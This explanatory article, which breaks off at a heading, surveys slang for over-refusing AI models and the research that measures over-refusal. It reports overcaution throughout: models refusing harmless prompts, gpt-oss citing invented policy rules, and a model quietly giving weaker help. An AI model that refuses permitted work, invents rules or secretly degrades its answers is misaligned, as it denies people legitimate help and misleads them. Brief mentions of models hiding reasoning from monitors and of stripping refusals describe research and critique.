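# "Safetymaxxed" and "safety slop": slang for AI models that refuse too much

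## What "safetymaxxed" and "safety slop" mean

"Safetymaxxed" and "safety slop" are slang insults, in the style of the message board 4chan and X, for AI language models that refuse too many requests. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell someone where to buy a can of coke because "coke" is also a name for cocaine. An article from Bocconi University, where researchers led work on the first dataset built to catch such mistakes, compares this question with one about where to buy a gram of coke. A model has good reason to refuse the second question, but if it also refuses the first, it is responding to the word "coke" and missing the meaning of the question. People who use the slang think developers have trained their models into making this mistake far too often.

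### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it has no settled habit of declining requests. It learns which requests to decline, and how, during safety training. Developers show it sample replies or grade the replies it produces, rewarding it for answering permitted requests helpfully and politely declining forbidden ones. A refusal is any reply that declines all or part of what the user asked. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request that the developer's own rules would allow the model to answer.

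In its account of how it trained GPT-5, OpenAI says that the older method trained models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt looked. This works well enough when the harm is obvious, but badly on what the company calls dual-use questions, where the same information could serve a good or a bad purpose. OpenAI's example is a technical question about fireworks, which could come from someone repairing a display or from someone who wants to hurt people. The model has only the wording of the question to tell them apart. A developer who worries most about the attacker will make the model quicker to refuse, so the person repairing the display is more likely to be refused too.

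"Guardrail" is a looser term for any measure that blocks or limits answers, whether the developer trained it into the model or added it as a separate filter. Some guardrails are adjustable. According to Cohere's *Safety Modes* documentation, customers can change how strict a model is to suit their business, but protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on.

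Most people use a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can loosen an overstrict guardrail or tighten a weak one at any time. The maker of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run them and alter them. OpenAI warns in the documentation for gpt-oss, its open-weight release, that determined attackers could retrain such a model to get past its refusals. The company could not then add protections or take the model back. Developers therefore have a reason to build in more caution before release, but annoyed users can try to remove it themselves.

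### Where the words come from

Merriam-Webster derives "maxxing" from internet and gaming slang built on "max", short for "maximize". It became famous through "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of a better appearance by anything from grooming to surgery. That word grew out of the incel community, whose members tend to believe that attracting women depends almost entirely on looks. The etymological entry *looksmaxxing / -maxxing* (2026) records the spelling with one x in a forum title from 29 June 2015. The double x appears on 4chan on 8 November that year, when an anonymous user recommended the practice to incels and another mocked it as "pure snake oil".

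The suffix "-maxxing" may have been in use by 2013. O'Toole (2026), in *looksmaxxing (2016)*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites an October 2013 tweet about "bench maxing", but the tweeter was a weightlifter and may only have meant lifting a personal maximum. In the same thread, the linguist Ben Zimmer dates the first evidence for the suffix to 2014.

People then attached the suffix to almost anything, from protein to baldness. In AI, they coined "benchmaxxing" from "benchmark", a standard test on which developers compare models. O'Toole (2026), in *-maxxing*, quotes an X post of 4 August 2025 that defines the verb as adding optimizations that raise benchmark results but do little for real use. Unlike "looksmaxxing", which people can use with pride about their own efforts, "benchmaxxed" is a criticism of someone else's model. "Safetymaxxed" follows the same pattern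 and implies that a developer pushed safety as high as it would go and let other qualities suffer.

"Slop" has a longer history. In 2016 users of 4chan coined "goyslop", from "goy", a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew. It is an antisemitic term for junk food, and later junk entertainment, that Jews supposedly push on everyone else. Language Log's *Ask LLOG*, a 2026 linguistics blog post, reports Wiktionary's suggestion that the internet sense of "slop" may be a shortening of this compound, but comes to doubt it, with good reason. Readers supplied much older examples, including an 1897 book review that complains of Americans "reading slop", and pig feed is an obvious enough metaphor that several people could have thought of it independently. The habit of putting another word in front, as in "safety slop", does seem new, and it adds contempt for whoever produces or consumes the slop. Read's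 *What is "slop," exactly?* collects compounds such as "fantasyslop" and "carslop", and notes that the wider usage has lost the antisemitic overtones.

People began applying "slop" to AI in reaction to the image generators of 2022, according to The Star's *First came spam. Now, with AI, we've got slop* (2024), which places the early uses on 4chan, on the programmers' forum Hacker News and in YouTube comments. The term reached a wider public two years later. A user called deepfates predicted on X that "slop" would become the word for unwanted AI output, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Willison (2024), a software developer, took up the idea the next day in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. Willison wanted a narrow term for mindlessly generated material thrust on people who did not ask for it, but people increasingly apply the word to all things AI, according to Scientific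 American.

Read defines slop as anything so fully optimized for its purpose that it has lost all character, which comes closer to what "safety slop" seems to mean. Read traces the blandness of AI-generated images and text to the stage of training in which human reviewers grade a model's output, since both the reviewers and the company have reasons to prefer what is safe and dull. The essay is about bland, interchangeable products of every kind, from film scripts to cars, and does not mention refusals. But safety training often uses the same kind of grading, and a stock apology followed by a stock warning fits the description well.

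"Safetymaxxed" describes a model or the company that made it, while "safety slop" describes the model's output, such as a boilerplate refusal, or the training that produced it.

This reading is based on how the parts are used in other compounds, because there is little record of the compounds themselves. Searches for "safetymaxxed", "safetymaxxing", "safety slop" and "safetyslop" turn up no dated use, so neither term has a known author or first appearance. This is weak evidence that nobody used them early, since 4chan deletes old threads and even the deepfates post has vanished from X along with the account. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes a user called Teortaxes, who saw little in gpt-oss "besides SAFETY and stem benchmaxing". That is the closest dated remark, but it doesn't join "safety" and "maxing" into one word. There is also no record of people applying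 "safetymaxxed" to Goody-2, a parody chatbot from 2024, at the time.

### Three accusations in one insult

In *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, Belshaw reports researcher Manoel Horta Ribeiro's objection that "AI slop" squeezes too many phenomena into "a single sneer". "Safety slop" has the same fault. It can mean that a model refuses harmless requests, that safety work has made it less capable or less knowledgeable, or that its safety is for show and mainly protects the company. Any one of these could be true of a model without the others, and they require quite different evidence.

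Over-refusal is the easiest to check because testers can count it. A tester gives the model a set of harmless prompts and records the share it refuses, known as the false refusal rate. The developer's rules must allow these prompts, because otherwise the model is refusing as its developer intended and the complaint is about the rules. The tester also needs some harmful prompts, since a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. Ordinary safety scores can't replace this test. Scale Labs, writing about cybersecurity, points out that most safety benchmarks treat a refusal as an unambiguous success, so a model can earn credit for refusing to help people who defend computer networks. Goody-2, which according to Moore, in *GOODY-2 is the world's most responsible AI model*, treats even "2+2" as dangerous, would score very well on such benchmarks. People who complain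 about over-refusal usually post screenshots, which show that a silly refusal happened once but not how often the model refuses.

Lost capability is much harder to establish. The best evidence would come from comparing two versions of a model that differ only in their safety work, on subjects unrelated to danger, but mostly only developers can run that comparison. If a model knows little about films or novels, safety work may be the cause, but the model may also be too small to store many facts, or its developer may have trained it mainly on mathematics and code. "Benchmaxxed" and "safetymaxxed" are therefore competing explanations for the same weakness. Open weights help a little, since users can remove the refusals and see whether the ability comes back. If it does not, they still cannot tell whether the developer left the knowledge out of the training data for safety or for another reason.

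The accusation that safety is for show is a claim about a company's motive. The direct evidence for motive is what people inside the company wrote or said when they made the decision. Without that, the guardrails themselves can offer indirect evidence. If they are strict where the company risks bad headlines or lawsuits but lax where someone could get hurt, that would suggest the company was protecting itself. So would guardrails that obstruct ordinary users but can be bypassed with a simple trick. Neither pattern is conclusive, since companies often fear lawsuits over things that do hurt people, and a protection can fail because the problem is hard.

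### Safety-washing, an accusation from the other side

This last charge resembles an older one, "safety-washing", which means claiming more safety than one delivers. The term is modelled on "greenwashing". *Beware safety-washing*, an essay circulating among people worried about AI risk by early 2023, lists some ways a company can do it. The company can choose whichever approach to safety is convenient, or set up a safety team with little power and show it to journalists. It can also say "safety" when it means that its model is unbiased and not hateful.

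People who accuse a company of safety-washing want it to do more for safety, while people who call its model safetymaxxed usually want less of what the company calls safety. The same company can face both complaints, and both may be fair if its chatbot refuses to tell rude jokes and its precautions against serious misuse are poor.

Critics of safety-washing have different ideas of what safety is, so they disagree about which part is fake. According to the 2023 essay, companies pass off work on bias and hate as safety while leaving the dangers of powerful AI unaddressed. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, makes nearly the opposite criticism. Khlaaf faults Anthropic for paying too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots can do now, for instance through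 everyday errors, and speaks of a "veneer of safety" in the company's marketing.

### What "safety" has come to cover

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) offers "concept creep" as an explanation for the confusion. The term is the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the way words about harm widen over time. A word can creep vertically, to cover milder cases of the same thing, or horizontally, to cover other kinds of things. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later crept vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to include adults in offices and messages online.

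To show that the meaning of "safety" has changed in the same way, Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment. By that definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where harm to health means death, injury or severe psychological damage. They find vertical creep in the growing concern with users' moods and general mental wellbeing. They find horizontal creep towards social injustices, such as biased hiring software, and towards existential risk, the possibility that some future AI escapes control and ends or cripples civilization.

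Their evidence, which consists of statements by governments, institutes and researchers, shows convincingly how broad the word "safety" is today. It shows less about how the meaning changed, since they do not count uses over time and they concede that safety science has other definitions. They also decline to call the change good or bad. A broad concept can make developers spell out which harms they have dealt with and for whom, but it can also grow to include almost everything. The philosopher John Tasioulas made that complaint after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, saying its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

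The baseline is useful for sorting what models refuse, although Fearnley and Habli do not use it for that. Some refusals come from content restrictions, which are rules against offensive, sexual, copyrighted or politically sensitive output. Offensive and sexual material came to be treated as a safety issue largely through vertical creep. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety benchmarks to cover it to protect users' mental wellbeing. Their classification does not include copyright. Other refusals come from severe-risk safeguards, which are measures against help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. These safeguards are meant to prevent deaths and wrecked infrastructure, which safety engineers have always counted as harms. Fearnley and Habli class existential risk as creep, but they mostly have in mind machines that escape human control, and a person using a chatbot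 to help make a pathogen is a more traditional kind of hazard.

"Safetymaxxed" can describe both a model that won't write a bawdy limerick and one that won't explain how to culture anthrax, but even a hundred examples of refused limericks wouldn't show whether the anthrax rule is sensible. The word also slightly misrepresents safety science. Engineers don't try to reduce risk to zero, which is usually impossible, and whether they call a system safe depends partly on how well it can do its job. By that standard, a chatbot that refused everything would not be the safest one.

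The two kinds of rule are not always clearly separate. Researchers at the ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, tested the guardrails of several open-weight models, including gpt-oss, with a mixed set of prompts. Some asked for bigotry, such as a persuasive case that the Holocaust never happened, and refusing those is a content restriction. Another asked how to make explosives, which is physically dangerous even if one homemade bomb falls short of a mass-casualty weapon. A third asked for the addresses of all the synagogues in a city, along with the nearest gun shops. That may be the most alarming request, even though it contains no offensive words and any map would supply the answer.

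## Goody-2 and the measurement of over-refusal

Goody-2 is a parody chatbot that refuses every request. Mike Lacher and Brian Moore, co-founders of the Los Angeles art studio Brain, released it in early February 2024 and named it after the phrase "goody two-shoes". The GOODY-2 website imitates an AI company's product page and shows sample refusals. When a user asks "What's 2+2?", the bot refuses on the grounds that an answer would favour a human-centred system of numbers. It won't explain why the sky is blue, because someone might stare at the sun. A customer who wants to return a pair of boots gets a warning about consumerism. Lacher writes in *GOODY-2* that the bot replied to more than half a million messages in its first two weeks.

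The website promises to reduce "brand risk" and delight compliance departments, so it partly mocks companies that worry about embarrassment. The makers mostly stayed in character. In NPR's *Introducing the new chatbot called Goody-2*, Moore describes customers who want an AI that will "do nothing but be safe". Lacher adds that people who fear irresponsible AI seem to fear a fully responsible one too. Hackaday's *Meet GOODY-2, The World's Most Responsible (And Least Helpful) AI* (2024) credits the makers with a point more sympathetic to developers, that it is hard to design guardrails that work for everyone.

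Moore also boasts of "a groundbreaking 0%" on standard benchmarks. The website lists three real tests, all about images and charts, on which GPT-4 scores between 77% and 79% and Goody-2 scores 0%. On PRUDE-QA, a test the makers invented, Goody-2 gets 99.8% and GPT-4 gets 28.3%.

PRUDE-QA is a joke, but a serious safety test that rewards every refusal could produce the same ranking. Such a test can identify dangerous models without distinguishing a model with good judgment from a useless one.

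Goody-2 sometimes answers requests it was designed to refuse. Commenters on Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots* (2024) got it to correct a misspelled sentence, though it then added a warning that corrections might lower the quality of discourse. Another user kept asking about Buddhism until it named five scholars. The makers intended a 100% refusal rate, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

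### Two rates and a base rate

Judging a model fairly requires both its false refusal rate and the share of harmful prompts it refuses. Goody-2, as designed, scores 100% on both, and a model that answers everything scores 0% on both.

Youden's J, a statistic from the evaluation of medical tests, is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A perfect model has a J of 1. Goody-2 and a model that answers everything both have a J of 0, because they treat harmful and harmless requests alike. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) used the statistic to compare 19 leading models on biology research prompts. The models refused from 0.1% to 94.6% of the same prompts. Grok 4.20 separated dangerous from legitimate requests best, with a J of 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

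A high J can still leave users with many wrong refusals, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses every harmful request but also 2% of the harmless ones. Its J is 0.98. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses all 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 20 wrong refusals for each right one. In general, the number of wrong refusals per right one is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*hp*), where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *h* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *f* is its false refusal rate. The model in the example would need a false refusal rate of about 0.1% to bring that number down to one.

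A developer could thus report excellent test scores even if nearly all the users its model refused had asked for something harmless. The guardrail might still be justified, depending on the harm it prevents. Annoying twenty users may be acceptable if it stops one person from making a pathogen, but not if it only prevents one rude poem.

The 2% in this example is a share of all harmless requests, and over-refusal tests do not measure that share. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few refusals. Testers therefore pick harmless prompts that look dangerous, and a model that refuses 2% of those probably refuses far less than 2% of everyday requests.

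### Killing a Python process

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first dataset of this kind. It contains 250 harmless questions, 25 for each of ten ways they can resemble dangerous ones. Some contain a word with two meanings, some set violence in a video game, and some ask for the private details of a fictional character. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to create 200 harmful counterparts. For example, "kill a Python process", programmers' term for stopping a program, became "kill a person".

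They tested Llama 2 and Mistral 7B with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), and GPT-4 with its standard system prompt. This table gives the share of prompts each model fully refused, with Goody-2 added for comparison.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 0.62 |
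| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 0.91 |
| Goody-2, as designed | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused to say where to buy a can of coke or how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacts to a word like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in dangerous examples during safety training, but could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

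Meta dropped the system prompt after criticism that included an early version of this research. The table shows that the prompt caused more than half of the full refusals, and anyone running the model could delete it. The remaining refusals could be just as silly. Without the prompt, Llama 2 declined on ethical grounds to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

The researchers consider refusing a harmless request a less serious mistake than complying with a harmful one. They say that such a refusal does not obviously cause harm in itself, and that some may be worth tolerating if they make a model much safer. They also warn that a good score does not prove that a model has good judgement in general, although a bad score does reveal a specific weakness.

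### Harder prompts

Newer models soon did well on XSTest, so Cui and colleagues automated the writing of harder prompts. They had Mixtral, a model with few restrictions, write harmful requests and then rewrite each as several harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse. Filtering left 80,000 prompts. They made a separate hard set from about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts.

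OR-Bench tested 32 models. On its hard set, Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the prompts, nearly matching Goody-2, while GPT-4o refused 6.7% and a version of Llama 3.1 refused 3%. The hard set exaggerates the problem because it contains only prompts that models had already refused. On the full set of 80,000 prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 73%, which is still very high for prompts that are supposed to be safe.

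Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For example, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refused 57% of the harmless prompts in the hard set. The January 2024 version refused 13% of them, but it refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no such relationship across 21 open-weight models, most of them small or old. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts, so a general reluctance to answer raises both numbers. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, so a model that gave an innocuous answer to a toxic prompt scored well. In their tests, frequent refusal was neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Airavata refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's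 harmless prompts but still produced harmful content for 11.7% of the harmful ones, while a small Qwen model kept both figures below 1%.

### Who decides that a prompt is harmless

Testers usually rely on their own judgement, not the developer's rules, to decide which questions are safe to answer. XSTest, for example, labels as safe a question about a can of coke, which is uncontroversial, and one about blowing up a fake hospital in a film, which is less so. The paper acknowledges that a developer might make a model refuse violent fictional requests on purpose, because people use fiction to trick models into giving real instructions.

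For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had three AI models vote on whether each prompt was safe. They also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge, but left it out because it was too conservative and often disagreed with the others. The Claude models' poor scores therefore partly reflect a standard set by competing companies' models, although Anthropic's own report on Claude 3.5 also indicated that Claude 3 refused too much.

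The vote also lets some harmful prompts through. In a comparison with expert labels, the AI judges passed 16% of the toxic prompts as safe. Since few of the rewritten prompts were toxic, the researchers estimate that about 1.8% of the approved prompts are harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the hard set contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so these errors could make up a noticeable part of the hard set. One prompt that the researchers count as safe asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area "safely and legally" for a demonstration, and a cautious human might want to know more before answering it.

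Testers must also decide what counts as a refusal. A common shortcut is to look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" at the start of a reply. When Röttger and colleagues tried this, it misclassified GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster, because the answer opened with condolences.

### Partial answers

OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025 to avoid a strict choice between answering and refusing. The new training grades a model's replies instead of teaching it to sort requests. A reply loses points for material that breaks the rules, and loses more if the material is more dangerous. Among replies that follow the rules, more helpful ones score higher, and a refusal can earn some points if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative. A model asked the fireworks question could explain general precautions and recommend the manufacturer's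 manual, but leave out the exact electrical details.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained either to comply or to refuse, and that its remaining mistakes were less serious. Giving partial help is sensible when the user's purpose is unclear, but it makes refusal rates harder to interpret, because a model can avoid refusing while leaving out what the user needed. Weidener and Brkić found that nine of 18 leading models gave hedged, partial help on dual-use biology prompts, which does not show up in a count of refusals.

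### Test results in 2026

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran six commercial models on the public tests in August 2026. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two AI judges, neither from the model's maker, agreed that it was one. The table includes FalseReject, a difficult set of harmless prompts from 2025, and HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts.

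| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard set (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

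The mistakes that made Llama 2 notorious have almost disappeared. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, since developers have had three years to train on its questions, but a drop from 38% to below 3% is hard to dismiss. Models still refuse many prompts in the harder sets. GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released with GPT-5, refused about a quarter of OR-Bench's hard prompts, so safe completions had not ended over-refusal.

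The table leaves out requests that a separate filter stopped before the model could finish a reply. This hardly affects the results for five of the six models, but Anthropic's filter blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench hard set for Opus 5. Across all the tests Jordan ran, including the harmful ones, the filter accounted for half of that model's refusals. The filter's refusals don't fit the term "safetymaxxed", which suggests that a developer trained caution into the model. The distinction makes little difference to the user, but a developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model.

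A single refusal is also weak evidence of what the model will do next time. Jordan resubmitted each refused harmless prompt four times to the model that had refused it. Most of the models gave a mixture of refusals and answers to about a tenth of these prompts, though the exact share depends heavily on how one counts replies that the judges disagreed on.

### Sending the question to a weaker model

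Anthropic relied on filters again when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the company said its chatbot would pass certain queries, including some on cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers look for restricted biology tasks and harmful output. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5, which has less knowledge that an attacker could use. Anthropic accepts the effect on legitimate users because it believes misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

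Routing is gentler than refusing, provided that users know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 showed a notice when it redirected biology and cybersecurity questions, but that Anthropic had also made it give weaker help with some AI-development work without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised after an outcry, and Willison records its promise that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. A hidden reduction in quality is worse than an open refusal in one respect, because the user doesn't know to look for help elsewhere. Tests that only count refusals would also fail to detect it.

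In practice, some users got no answer from any model. For *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) sent Fable 5 thousands of medical questions through Anthropic's interface for software developers. The model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The refused cases included phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that hospitals routinely test newborns for. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the same questions. Rewording the diagnostic request more neutrally helped with only 9.3% of the refused cases.

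None of the refused requests appeared to reach a weaker model. Bloomberg described the routing as a chatbot feature, which may be why it did not operate here, but Okonkwo and colleagues could not see what caused the refusals. They also asked most questions only once.

Their results show how easily someone could mistake refusal for ignorance. Fable 5 scored 79.7% on the licensing questions when refusals counted as wrong answers, well below its predecessors, but 96.6% on the questions it answered. The refused questions were not especially difficult, since the other three models all got most of them right.

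Anthropic had said that its safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is compatible with the medical results because most people don't use a chatbot to diagnose rare diseases, but the average is almost useless to a doctor who does.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Fable 5 is an extreme case. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. It also found that models can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. Weidener and Brkić found that some models refused almost nothing and others almost everything, which also suggests that much depends on each company's choices.

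Models still refuse requests because of the words they contain, and this does more damage in cybersecurity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in which people defend computer networks. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one built with a strong focus on safety. They refused 30.5% of the prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar prompts without them. Defenders can hardly avoid these words, because they need to describe the attack they are trying to stop.

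## The complaint about OpenAI's gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and many of the first people to try them complained that they were too cautious. The models were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and the smaller 21 billion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the smaller needs only 16 GB of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. Both come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them, even commercially.

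OpenAI had planned to launch the models in July, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the release to allow more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

### How OpenAI trained the rules in

OpenAI began its safety work on the models by filtering their training data. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company removed harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, using filters it had already built for GPT-4o. A model can't be coaxed into explaining something it never learned, even after someone has removed its refusals, unless they also train it on the missing material.

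OpenAI then trained the models to reason about its safety rules, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Earlier safety training mostly left a model to infer the rules from examples, but this method teaches it the safety policies directly and has it practise applying them to requests. When asked for something that might be illegal, the model should recall the relevant rule and decide whether it covers the request before answering or refusing. OpenAI also taught gpt-oss to put the instructions of whoever hosts the model above those of the user, so that a user could not simply tell it to ignore its operator.

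OpenAI did not train the models' chain of thought to look acceptable. Its researchers had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway, and they wanted developers to be able to monitor the reasoning. As a result, OpenAI warned, the reasoning could include made-up content, and developers should not show it to users without filtering or summarizing it first. Anyone who ran the model could still read all of it.

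### What users found

Many of the complaints were about the reasoning that users could read. On Hacker News, a user called NitpickLawyer said the model quoted the policy "quite religiously" in every refusal they had seen. Another user complained that the reasoning consisted mostly of checking the request against the policy.

One user asked gpt-oss to translate a chapter of a science-fiction novel. The model refused, citing a rule against discussing minors in sexualized contexts. The user split the book into smaller and smaller pieces to find the cause, which was an innocent two-sentence romantic remark about two 17-year-old side characters. Few people would object to the rule, but the model applied it to a passage that did not break it and refused to translate the whole chapter as a result.

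Sherveen Mashayekhi, quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to name the song or search the web for the words. It came up with "a thousand other songs" instead. Given a famous line from Eminem's "Lose Yourself", it suggested songs including "I Want You Back" and "Piano Man". A rule against reproducing copyrighted lyrics hardly justifies this, because naming a song does not reproduce its lyrics and the user had already typed the words.

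The strangest example, from busssard's *OpenAI OSS Model Policy Contains Directions on Rokos Basilisk* (2025), concerns a limerick about a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who did not help to create it. In its reasoning, the model cited a section of OpenAI's policy headed "Basilisk" and quoted from it several times. busssard believed the section was real, but the quotations don't match. In one version the policy bans any discussion of hypothetical harmful AI, in another it bans only instructions for building one, and in a third it bans advice that leads to "increased fear". The model almost certainly made the rule up while reasoning. Another user, Henry, found a rule against simulating "a specific named brain scan", which also looks invented.

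Deliberative alignment may make this kind of mistake more likely, because the model has to recall the policy from memory and can get rules wrong just as it gets facts wrong. A made-up rule also makes a refusal harder to classify, because it looks like company policy even though the company may never have written it.

Mockery quickly followed. Teortaxes wrote "It's VERY safe" before the jibe about "SAFETY and stem benchmaxing". Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, thought the caution made sense. People can attack an open model in more ways than a closed one, so its developer must either use defences that annoy users more or accept that its defences will fail early. Mowshowitz thinks most open-weight developers do the latter.

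### How often the models refuse

These anecdotes don't show how often gpt-oss refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's published safety tests don't measure this either, because a model passes them whenever it refuses. Both gpt-oss models did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on the older of these tests and often did better on a harder one.

Critics therefore turned to SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to help write controversial speech. An AI judge marks each reply as complete, evasive or a denial, and a model's compliance rate is the share marked complete. VentureBeat reported the day after the release that gpt-oss-120b had a compliance rate of under 40%, near the bottom among comparable open models. In a later update, SpeechMap reported a rate of about 64% across all 269 models it had tested. AI judges often disagree about individual replies, but when the project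 changed judges, the typical model's compliance rate moved by only about one percentage point.

A low SpeechMap score doesn't necessarily mean a high false refusal rate, because not all the prompts are harmless. They include requests for arguments in favour of traditional gender roles and of a government ban on AI. The project's maker, who goes by xlr8harder, concedes in AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* that many are "intentionally provocative, offensive or immoral". A developer may have decided that its model should refuse some of them, and xlr8harder does not think every model should aim for 100%. An evasive essay also lowers the score as much as a flat refusal.

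VentureBeat suggested that the model's caution might come at the expense of accurate information. SpeechMap tests whether a model will argue for a position, not whether it gets facts right, so its results can't show that. They do show that gpt-oss-120b is unusually reluctant to write contentious opinion. OpenAI's other models have the same tendency. SpeechMap ranked OpenAI 16th of 19 labs by their recent models' willingness to help.

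*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models refuse military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that an AI model might treat as unsafe. The researchers also used gpt-oss-120b to generate a separate set of 1,047 questions. The table shows the share that some of the models refused.

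| Model | Veterans' questions refused | Generated questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.0% | 95.3% |

So the larger gpt-oss model refused almost every question it had written itself. The researchers had asked it for legitimate military questions that a model would probably treat as unsafe, and then had it remove any about illegal activities. A model that predicts its own refusals well would produce this result. Still, gpt-oss-120b seems to be able to classify a question as legitimate in one setting and refuse it in another.

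The 97% figure is not good evidence of a general rate. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. They deliberately collected questions that models tend to refuse, and they judged whether a question was legitimate by what a soldier needs to know, which may differ from what OpenAI's rules allow.

Refusal rates can depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-5 mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions but only 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Jordan's tests. A gpt-oss model could likewise refuse nearly everything about warfare and answer almost everything else. Jordan did not test gpt-oss, so how it would do on XSTest or OR-Bench is unknown.

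The table also shows that OpenAI's closed models refused nearly as many of the veterans' questions as gpt-oss did, which casts doubt on the idea that the company made gpt-oss far more cautious because it was releasing the weights. The models differ more in how they decline. On the generated set, GPT-5 mini gave vague or partial replies to 8.7% of the questions, while gpt-oss-120b gave no such replies. GPT-5's safe completions seem to have had little influence on gpt-oss.

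### Ignorance is not refusal

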